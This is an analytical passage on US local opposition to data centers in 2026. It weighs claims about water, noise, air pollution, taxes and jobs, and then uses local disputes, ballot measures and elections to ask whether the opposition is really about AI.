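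The Congressional Research Service also gives a figure of about 2% of all US water consumption, but this seems too high. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030, which would be 4% to 7% of the water consumed by customers of public water systems. At that rate, 17 billion gallons is about 1% of what those customers consume, and a much smaller share of the national total, which includes irrigation.

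Generating a data center's electricity and making its equipment typically take much more water than the data center itself uses, according to Pacific Institute (2026). Some estimates of this indirect use are much larger because they include water consumed by hydroelectric power, according to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026). But the indirect use usually happens somewhere else, so it matters little to a town deciding whether its own water system can supply a data center.

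Towns do have reason to worry about the capacity of their water systems. Public water systems supply an estimated 97% of the water data centers use on site, and those systems have to meet demand on the hottest day of the year. Data centers that cool by evaporation need the most water on those same days. Han and colleagues find that a data center's highest daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times.

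A data center that averages 200,000 gallons a day might need 1.2 million on a hot July afternoon. In the most recent federal survey, from 2006, water systems serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people could on average treat 840,000 gallons a day more than they needed at their peak. A typical system of that size could supply the data center's average demand but not its peak, and comparing annual totals wouldn't reveal the shortfall.

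Data centers' demand for water has been large relative to the local supply in several places. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority responded to a data center's request for 6 million gallons a day by saying, "we just don't have the water." According to county records in Virginia, expanding one project's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available for other development. Even average use can be a large share of a small city's supply. Google's data centers used about a quarter of the water supply in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021, according to Fortune (2026).

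A developer can sometimes pay to solve a water supply problem. In a Wisconsin town with less than 2 million gallons a day to spare, a request for 1.2 million led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. But such work can take years. One Indiana data center may not run at full capacity until 2031, when it is due to receive its full allocation of 8 million gallons a day. That data center recirculates the water that cools its servers, but on the hottest days it evaporates other water to get rid of the heat. The Rainey Center's statement that data centers reuse the same water for years can therefore be true of the water that cools the servers, but not of all the water a data center uses.

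A data center can avoid evaporating water by using dry cooling, but this takes more electricity. At one company's new sites in Louisiana, evaporative cooling reduces electricity demand by 25% to 35% during summer peaks. A developer who chooses dry cooling to address complaints about water may therefore make complaints about power more justified.

Masley says nobody has been able to show him a case in which a data center's normal operation harmed residents' access to water. Critics often mention a Georgia couple whose wells ran dry, but he attributes that to construction. Han and colleagues, who don't describe dry taps either, are concerned with whether water systems have spare capacity, who pays to expand them and what else a town could have done with the water. Residents are sometimes right that their water system can't handle a data center, but their taps are unlikely to run dry.

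Ruth would accept a cannery that uses as much water as the data center. If the cannery draws its water evenly through the year and the data center draws most of its water in July, she has a good reason, unrelated to AI, to treat them differently.

Residents can have trouble finding out which kind of data center they are getting. The Congressional Research Service notes that the federal government has never systematically assessed data centers' water use, and that agreements between towns and operators may restrict what either can disclose. Opponents and companies can also cite very different published figures for the same site. Meta's data center in northeast Louisiana is registered to use more than 23 million gallons a day, about 15 times the 1.5 million the company expects it to average.

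### Noise

Whether the noise complaint is true depends mostly on how close people live to a data center. The Great Oak subdivision in Prince William County, Virginia, is about 600 feet from a group of Amazon data centers, and its residents have complained since 2022 that a constant low hum disturbs their sleep. Potomac Local (2025) reports that Amazon replaced rooftop fans and installed acoustic covers in 2024. This cut the noise by about 10 decibels, which people hear as roughly half as loud, but residents still found it intrusive.

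In February 2025, an acoustic consultant hired by the county reported low-frequency tones near Great Oak that residents could probably hear indoors, though not at levels associated with vibrations people can feel (Nelson Acoustical, 2025). In May, the consultant found that the data centers' noise was too mixed with traffic noise to measure separately. It said the low-frequency noise didn't appear to exceed the limits it was using and that indoor levels "should be tolerable". It also suggested that years of louder noise may have made residents more sensitive to the noise that remained.

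Residents complained before the repairs, when the noise was about twice as loud, and the consultant measured it afterwards, so these findings don't show that the residents imagined the problem. It is less clear how much the remaining hum would bother someone who had just moved in.

Noise limits can also miss the sound people complain about. Virginia measures noise on a scale that gives less weight to low frequencies, because human ears are less sensitive to them. The scale subtracts about 39 decibels at 31.5 hertz, near the bottom of human hearing, according to a commentary in News From The States. The adjustment is smaller at 90 hertz, where the consultant found the clearest tone, but a data center can still meet the limit while its neighbors hear a hum. Loudoun County staff warned that regulating such tones might put the county at a disadvantage in attracting data centers.

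The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, argues that large data centers aren't much louder than a library or a normal conversation, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). Linn Valley's guide for residents, *Noise & Infrasound*, explains that a decibel figure means little without the distance at which it was measured. Duration matters too, since most people would object to noise as loud as a normal conversation outside their bedroom window if it lasted all night.

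Masley accepts that data centers built right next to homes create noise pollution. Few Americans live that close to one, so direct experience of noise can explain some of the fiercest local fights but very little of the opposition in national polls. Most people who mention noise in those polls must have heard about it from someone else.

### Air pollution and the Memphis site

Most data centers take their power from the grid, so much of the pollution they cause comes from power plants elsewhere. Masley says the world's largest cluster of data centers emits about as much fine-particle pollution into its county as a single gas plant, although it uses as much energy as a large city. Its nitrogen oxide emissions are much higher, but he thinks they mostly disperse before they become dangerous.

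The data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, is harder to defend as clean. It has generated some of its own electricity with on-site gas turbines, whose exhaust enters the air nearby. Masley says that Musk's data centers added pollution to residential areas that were already heavily polluted, and he calls this the clearest case of a data center he would have wanted to stop.

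The Memphis case shows that a data center can do serious local harm, but not that most do. A resident whose county is considering one should ask whether it will have turbines, how many, and how close they will be to homes. She would learn little from a countywide average, because people who live beside a turbine breathe more of its exhaust than people ten miles away.

Memphis may also become less unusual. Han and colleagues note that companies increasingly build their own power plants, usually gas-fired, because the grid can't supply them quickly enough. When Masley offers reassurance about on-site generation, he assumes that operators follow the Environmental Protection Agency's usual rules. In June 2026, the agency said it would not set national standards for data centers, according to University of Colorado researchers.

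If a company keeps the Ratepayer Protection Pledge by installing its own gas turbines, its neighbors may get lower bills but more air pollution.

### Taxes and jobs

Data centers in Virginia pay large amounts of tax, as supporters say, and also get large tax breaks, as opponents say. A 2024 study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which does research for the state's legislature, found that data centers provided up to 31% of local revenue in places where the industry was well established, with the highest share in Loudoun County. It also found that a state sales-tax exemption saved the industry $928 million in fiscal year 2023.

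The two figures are compatible because the county and the state collect different taxes. Loudoun taxes the computers inside the buildings as business property, and a building full of AI chips is worth a lot. The state gives up revenue by exempting those computers from sales tax. A Loudoun resident may gain far more than the exemption costs them, while a Virginian in a county with no data centers shares that cost and gets little of the revenue.

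The exemption costs the state the full $928 million only if all the companies would have built in Virginia without it. If half would have gone to another state, Virginia would not have collected sales tax on their computers anyway, and Loudoun would have collected less property tax. Nobody can observe what the companies would have done, so people who agree on the size of the exemption can still disagree about whether it is a giveaway.

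Loudoun is also unusual because it has far more data centers than most counties will ever have and can tax them heavily without driving them away. A county that waives most of its property tax to attract its first data center won't get the same result. Masley thinks data centers pay large amounts of tax almost everywhere, except possibly in Michigan.

The argument about jobs is similar. The commission credited the industry with 74,000 jobs in Virginia, a figure that Broadband Breakfast links to, but most of the economic benefit came from construction. Once open, a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employed about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. That won't replace a closed factory's workforce, but a county that mainly wants revenue may still prefer a data center to a factory, since 50 employees need fewer roads and school places than 2,000.

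### Whether these harms are ordinary

Besides his concessions about noise and Musk's sites, Masley accepts that data centers will add meaningfully to US carbon emissions and can sometimes raise electricity bills. But he argues that they are no worse than other light industry. He has asked his critics for a specific case that data centers are especially harmful, and says he has yet to receive a comprehensive one.

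The comparison is fair for national water use, and probably for most of the air pollution. It is less convincing for electricity. Few light industries could add $29.4 billion to the cost of one region's capacity auctions, and a furniture factory that might open in three years doesn't raise anyone's bill today. Masley found that average household bills nationwide were unaffected as of 2025, but that doesn't show that bills in Maryland were unaffected.

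The argument is also less convincing for peak water demand. Han and colleagues find that data centers have much higher peaks than ordinary customers such as homes and offices, and that they evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with roughly 12% for other users of public systems. Masley himself says he has received one good account of how data centers can disrupt water rights in particular areas, and he plans to answer it.

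A reader who lives near the Saline Township site in Michigan replied to Masley by describing dozens of double gravel trucks driving through the center of town each day and highly paid corporate lawyers overwhelming a board of volunteers. The site is in the middle of farms that families have worked for generations. A comparison of gallons or kilowatt-hours would include none of this. A large warehouse or car factory might bring the same trucks, though, so the reply is better evidence that the harm is real than that data centers are unusual.

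People can reasonably oppose ordinary harms, such as those of living next to a furniture factory. But if Masley is right that the harms of data centers are ordinary, it is harder to explain why data centers poll so much worse than warehouses. Either people overestimate the harms, or they see less benefit in a data center, or something else about it bothers them.

### From false complaints to hidden motives

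Some commentators choose the last of these explanations without ruling out the first, as in Garimella's argument about electricity prices. Masley says that people he knows who fear AI often imply that ordinary protesters are "secretly worried" about it too. The argument is that the complaints are false, so they can't be the real reason, and the real reason must be AI.

Even if every complaint were false, that wouldn't show that opponents have a hidden motive, because people often act on false beliefs. Suppose Ruth has heard that the data center will lower the aquifer by forty feet, while the county's engineer expects it to fall by two inches. She is badly wrong about the water, but her belief still explains why she is at the hearing. To understand her opposition, we need to know what she believes and whether she would change her mind if she stopped believing it, and we can't learn either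 from the engineer's measurements.

Americans have had many chances to pick up false beliefs about data centers. A senator and two national news organizations presented a wholesale price as a household bill. Many Americans have also seen their own electricity costs rise by about 42%, so the claim would have seemed plausible. Heatmap found large majorities opposed to data centers even in regions where PJM's auctions don't affect anyone's bill. Many of those opponents may be mistakenly blaming data centers for increases that had other causes, and they wouldn't need a hidden motive to do so.

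A better version of the argument is that people are unusually willing to believe bad things about data centers because they dislike AI. This could well be true, and Masley allows for something like it, but the fact that the beliefs are false isn't evidence for it. A researcher could test it by asking people who follow the news equally closely how much water a data center uses, then comparing the answers of those who like AI with the answers of those who don't. If both groups overestimated by the same amount, the error probably came from the coverage. If only those who disliked AI overestimated, their opinion of AI probably influenced what they believed.

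Many of these complaints are true. PJM's customers are paying for data centers that don't exist yet, Newton County doesn't have 6 million gallons of water a day to spare, and the residents of Great Oak did hear a hum. Even if false complaints did reveal a hidden motive, commentators who assume the complaints are false couldn't apply that argument to these people.

A complaint about data centers can be true and still be motivated by AI, so proving it true doesn't show that AI has nothing to do with the opposition. Suppose Dale lives in Maryland and pays an extra $9 a month because of data centers. His complaint about his bill is accurate, but he might pay the $9 without protest if it kept a children's hospital running. He resents it because he thinks he is paying for AI that will take his daughter's job.

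The reader from Saline Township seems to have had both kinds of reason. The reader listed the trucks, which were real, along with the lawyers and the farmland, but also described neighbors who were already uneasy about the pace of change and felt that things were out of their control. By this account, the neighbors were ready to protest but had no target until a company arrived that looked like a caricature of Silicon Valley.

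## What happens in local fights and elections

When a developer proposes a data center, residents go to meetings, sign petitions, sue and vote officials out. Developers often change their plans in response, and how residents react to those changes is evidence, beyond their answers to pollsters, of what they wanted.

Someone who worries only about local harm would probably accept the same data center if it were built elsewhere or the problem were fixed, while someone who wants to slow AI would probably still oppose it. Someone who distrusts the developer would probably dismiss a promise but might accept terms that a court would enforce. But a group that rejects a developer's first offer may only be bargaining for a better one.

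### Sun's interviews

In *No data centers in my backyard*, Jasmine Sun describes visiting towns with data center disputes, including some in Wisconsin and Michigan, to find out whether the revolts were about AI, energy costs or "good old NIMBYism". She interviewed activists, workers, planners, politicians and other residents. She thinks data centers burden their neighbors about as much as factories or solar farms do. She argues that people hate data centers much more because residents felt they had no choice, saw little benefit, and already distrusted companies and the government.

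Non-disclosure agreements are part of the reason residents felt they had no choice. Before announcing a project, a developer may ask local officials to promise not to reveal its name or plans, and it may have ordinary business reasons, such as keeping land prices down. But residents may not hear about the data center until officials are nearly ready to vote, and the officials who assure them it will be safe are the ones who agreed to keep it secret. That gives residents good reason to doubt what those officials say about water or taxes, even when it's accurate. In Wisconsin, people also remembered Foxconn, an electronics company that had promised the state a huge factory and thousands of jobs, most of which never came.

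Sun found that bigger offers sometimes made people more suspicious, because they saw the offers as bribes. This supports Garimella's claim that people see a large incentive as a warning sign, though Sun doesn't estimate how many reacted this way. Some people also refuse money offered to them personally. Darbro reports that in early 2026 two Kentucky farmers, Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare, turned down $26 million for land that a developer wanted for a 2,000-acre data center. But they may have wanted to keep farming, in which case they would have refused to sell for other kinds of development too.

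Sun concludes that the backlash is "more about populism than about AI". She heard little about specific harms from AI. Several activists told her that they weren't against technology, but also that a tool for writing emails wasn't worth a data center in their backyard. That objection is close to Ruth's view of chatbots, and it makes AI part of the cause, though these activists seem to find AI useless more than frightening. Enough benefits for the town could still win over people who think AI is useless, but probably not people who think it is dangerous.

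Sun's interviews can't show how common these views are. Activists also have a reason to deny being against technology, because that label makes them easy to dismiss. Still, her conclusion deserves some weight because she didn't start out believing it. She writes that by the end of the trip she and her friends felt slightly ashamed of the caricatures they had believed.

### Box Elder County, Utah

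The Stratos Project in northern Utah is a useful case because the developer made several concessions and opponents had months to respond. FOX 13 News Utah describes the original plan as a data center and power campus of roughly 40,000 acres (more than 60 square miles). Kevin O'Leary's company, O'Leary Digital, leads the project with support from a state development agency.

Box Elder County commissioners passed two resolutions in May 2026 that allowed the Stratos data center project to go ahead. Commissioner Lee Perry says the commission had little power to block it because the county had no rules for data centers and hadn't zoned large parts of its land, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

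Critics objected to the project's effects on water, power demand, air quality and the Great Salt Lake. A group called Grow the Flow held four public forums in about two months (McKane, 2026, *MIDA Board member faces questions at Box Elder data center forum*). Five residents sued because they felt the authorities hadn't adequately consulted them. Other opponents petitioned for a county vote on the two resolutions and sued when the county stopped the petition.

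Several of these demands were about who gets to decide, which fits general distrust. The rest were mostly about local harms, and none of the demands was about AI. A site far from the Great Salt Lake would have addressed one of the main objections without slowing AI.

In June the developers agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns. *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint* (Sandor, 2026) dates the agreement to about a month after the backlash began. By October the developers had also promised to limit the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts of generating capacity, to consume less than 900,000 gallons of water a day on average, and to publish their water withdrawals every year. KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reported that much of the public debate had died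 down by then.

The quiet is some evidence that opponents cared mainly about local harms, because a smaller site and a water limit shouldn't have satisfied people who mainly wanted to stop AI. But opponents may not have been satisfied, since three lawsuits were still in court and environmental groups later challenged the project's application for water. Some people may also have gone quiet because the county had approved the project and stopped their petition, leaving them little to do. The concessions were also smaller than they sound, because people involved in the project have said it could eventually have up to 9 gigawatts of generating capacity.

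Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost the Republican primary in June, and KSL reports that Stratos contributed to their defeat. That month the county also paused new data centers for 180 days but exempted Stratos. In early December, before the pause ran out, the commissioners unanimously banned large data centers from the county's unincorporated land. They still allow small ones in some areas if they need less than 10 megawatts of power and consume less than 10 acre-feet of water (about 3.3 million gallons) a year. Stratos can still go ahead, although its first phase alone would need 150 times as much power as the new rules allow, and the project may eventually use 100 times as much water.

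The county has banned only big AI data centers. A 10-megawatt building is still allowed, and it could power nearly a hundred cabinets of AI chips. County staff took suggestions from opponents of Stratos when they wrote the rules, which suggests that size and water mattered to at least some of those opponents. However, a county full of people who hated AI might have passed the same rules, because counties are used to regulating land and water and would struggle to check what a company's computers are calculating.

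### Saline Township and Ypsilanti, Michigan

Local officials in Saline Township voted against a data center for OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, forcing a settlement that let the project go ahead. Governor Gretchen Whitmer attended the groundbreaking on June 1, 2026, with the chief executives of OpenAI, Oracle and the developer, Related Digital (Lim, 2026, *AI backlash*). People were still protesting on July 30, and a photograph from that day shows a demonstrator with a sign reading "Water is Life".

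Construction had been under way for eight weeks, so probably few of the protesters expected to stop it. They may have wanted better terms, or to discourage the next developer, or to put their anger on record. By then a company had also overridden their elected board, which gave them a new reason to be angry. Someone who had never worried about water or AI could have joined for that reason alone.

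It's unclear whether the protesters would have stopped if Related Digital had accepted the township's vote and moved to an old factory site in Detroit. If they would have, they weren't trying to slow AI. CoStar reports that some developers are already moving to existing industrial sites to avoid opposition. If data centers there meet much less resistance, that would support Robert Bryce's view that people are defending land.

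A nearby dispute offers a limited test of whether people object mainly to billionaires and tech companies. In April the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority began a one-year halt on new water and sewer service to data centers. Fortune (2026) reports that this blocked a project of the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, neither of which is a tech company. If people opposed data centers only because they resented tech billionaires, a university's project probably wouldn't have been blocked. But Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, so some residents may have had a separate objection. The utility's board also applied the halt to every data center, so its decision doesn't show how residents felt about this one.

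Officials in Merrillville, Indiana, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers so they could first see how one in a neighboring town affected its surroundings, according to Fortune. This suggests they were undecided about whether a data center would do harm, rather than opposed to AI, because watching the neighboring town's traffic and water use would teach them nothing about AI.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

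Data Center Watch keeps the best-known count of disputes over data centers. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) finds that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months (Fortune, 2026).

The total combines projects that will never open with projects that may open a few months late, so opponents stopped less than $130 billion of construction. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counted at least 25 cancellations in 2025, when nearly 100 projects faced some opposition.

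Opposition in Heatmap's polls rose most between February and May, and many of the new groups had already formed by the end of March. News of local fights may therefore have helped turn national opinion against data centers. Or the number of groups and national opposition may both have risen because companies were proposing more projects.

Data Center Watch also says communities have learned an "opposition playbook". If a group in Indiana copies its arguments from one in Virginia that won by talking about noise, its speeches are better evidence of what works at a hearing than of why its members came. The more these groups learn from each other, the less their similar complaints count as independent evidence. Researchers would learn more by recording what the developer offered in each dispute, whether opponents accepted it, and whether they kept campaigning after the developer moved elsewhere.

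### Campaigns that name AI

Some national campaigns name AI as their target. The Humans First protests of July 18, 2026 were against AI itself. The bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez would halt data center construction nationwide, so its supporters aren't asking developers to build elsewhere in the United States.

The concerns people raise in these campaigns depend partly on the event, so they are poor evidence of what local groups secretly want. People who dislike AI are the most likely to travel to a protest against it, and people who care about water are the most likely to attend a hearing on a water permit. An official at the hearing may also stop anyone who strays from the permit. Someone who went to both might speak sincerely about his daughter's job at the protest and about the aquifer at the hearing.

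The overlap in membership between local groups and campaigns against AI would be more revealing. If most members of local groups also joined the campaigns, and stayed after their own dispute ended, their behavior would be good evidence that the opposition is about AI. If the campaigns drew mostly on city residents with no data center proposed nearby, they would be a separate movement that shares some of the local groups' goals.

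### Claims of Chinese influence

Sun noticed that people everywhere suspected their opponents of taking money. The best-known accusation came from O'Leary, who claimed without evidence that more than 90% of Stratos protesters were paid and bused in. The Salt Lake Tribune's reporting disputes this, according to Fortune (2026). O'Leary then said on television that two Utah organizations, Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, were working for the Chinese government.

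He has since withdrawn that claim. On June 26 the Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo told viewers that O'Leary had no evidence that China funded either group, and the network apologized. *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers* (Berger, 2026), published by the progressive watchdog Media Matters, quotes the correction. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that Alliance for a Better Utah had revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years of the past decade. The two groups have sued O'Leary for defamation.

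There is better evidence that someone in China tried to influence the debate online. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and posted comments and cartoons on X claiming that data centers were raising ordinary people's electricity costs. They often linked to real news stories about the capacity auctions that have raised costs for PJM's customers.

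Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond the accounts running it. This finding is more believable coming from OpenAI than from a group that opposes data centers, because OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit if the public blamed China for the opposition.

The operators wrote about power bills instead of trying to frighten Americans about AI, presumably because they thought this would work better. But they badly misjudged their audience, so their choice isn't reliable evidence of what Americans care about.

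FDD (2026), a national security think tank, takes the threat more seriously. It points out that in 2022 China used fake accounts, some posing as Texans, to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants in Texas and Oklahoma. Senator Tom Cotton has asked the Justice Department to investigate propagandists linked to China. The 2022 campaign shows that China has a motive and has tried this before, but it doesn't show that Chinese propaganda has changed anyone's mind about data centers.

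Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told Michigan Public that his team hadn't found much evidence of foreign influence on the data center debate. He can't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thinks the people talking about data centers are real people with real opinions. Masley (2026) writes in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party does fund some fringe American groups that now campaign against data centers. In one or two places, these groups and many angry residents helped block a project.

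Even a successful foreign campaign would explain only where people's worries about their bills came from, and American news coverage is a far bigger source of those worries.

### Moratoriums and ballot measures

Maine's legislature came closest to halting data center construction statewide. It passed a bill that would have paused construction until November 2027, according to MultiState, but Governor Mills vetoed it. She was willing to sign a version that exempted the project in Jay, which suggests that she, at least, thought the right site and benefits could justify a data center.

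Local voters have been much less hesitant. Port Washington, Wisconsin, is already the site of a data center project that President Trump supports. In April, its voters chose by roughly two to one to restrict future projects. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, calls it the first such vote.

In June, Monterey Park, California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centers permanently. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that the ban was presented to voters as a way to protect air, drinking water, public health, and electricity and water rates. Only another public vote can lift it. A city worried only about water could have limited water use and let officials enforce the limit. Voters instead took the decision away from officials, perhaps because they didn't trust them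 to negotiate.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election reference site Ballotpedia.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
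| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Public vote required for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Nonbinding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Nonbinding statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning of land that would allow data centers | 4 | Rejected |
| Permission for data centers in a particular area | 1 | Rejected |
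| Approval of terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

Harwood, North Dakota, in the last row, is the exception because its review would have applied to other kinds of development too. Towns in Maine adopted all three of the six-month moratoriums, though their governor had refused to approve a statewide moratorium.

Only 5 of the 27 approved measures banned data centers completely. Several of the others look like attempts to get better terms. In Perry, Ohio, for example, voters required developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. We would expect this from people who distrust developers but might still accept a data center.

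Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. A cannery that used that much water would need a vote too. The rule fits very well with the view that opposition to data centers is about local harms, because it applies regardless of what a development is for.

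But a measure's wording is better evidence of what its drafters wanted, or thought would survive in court, than of what the thousands who voted for it wanted. Someone who only wanted to protect the water supply would have voted for the Grove City rule, and so would someone who wanted to stop AI everywhere, because it was the strongest measure available.

Reports from the campaign mostly describe local concerns. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers when he knocked on their doors. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure as a concern alongside electricity costs and local control. Neither article includes a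 survey of why people voted as they did.

### Elections for office

Votes for candidates are harder to interpret as views on data centers. Candidates who criticized data centers did well in several states in the November 2025 elections, but Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind.

It is also hard to tell how much data centers affected the 2026 midterms. By November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and were on course to control at least 50 of the country's 99 legislative chambers, according to Bonatesta. Voters had many reasons to choose Democrats besides data centers, although Democratic voters are more opposed to them than Republican voters are. In TrueDot's October poll, only a third of those first asked whether data centers had influenced their vote at all said yes.

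A vote for a Democrat also wasn't clearly a vote against data centers. One Democratic governor celebrated the groundbreaking of the Michigan project, and another vetoed Maine's moratorium. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) likewise describes the issue as cutting across party lines and producing unexpected alliances.

The Box Elder primary is better evidence, because Republicans voted out two Republican commissioners who had recently approved a data center. Party loyalty can't explain that result, but we can't tell from it whether voters were angrier about the water or about how quickly the commissioners had agreed.

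### How far these places stand for the country

Disputes happen where developers want to build, and those places aren't a random sample of the country. In February, Heatmap analyst Charlie Clynes said that most data centers facing new fights were in sparsely populated, Republican areas, as Berger reports. Residents there may care more about wells and farmland than most Americans do, so studying only their hearings would probably make the opposition look more local and less concerned with AI than it is nationally.

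The ballot measures include many more people than the hearings, since voting takes less effort than spending an evening at a county meeting. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters in the November measures rejected data center development. That is close to the 75% opposed in Heatmap's August poll, so the opposition people express in polls probably holds up when their vote affects their own town. But citizens started more than half of the measures, presumably where they expected to win, so the share opposed may be lower in a national vote.

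Organizers are an even smaller and less typical group. If each of the 833 groups in Data Center Watch's count had 500 active members, they would have about 400,000 members, or fewer than three of every thousand American adults who oppose a local data center. Whether all or none of them were trying to slow AI would make almost no difference to the reasons behind Gallup's 71%.
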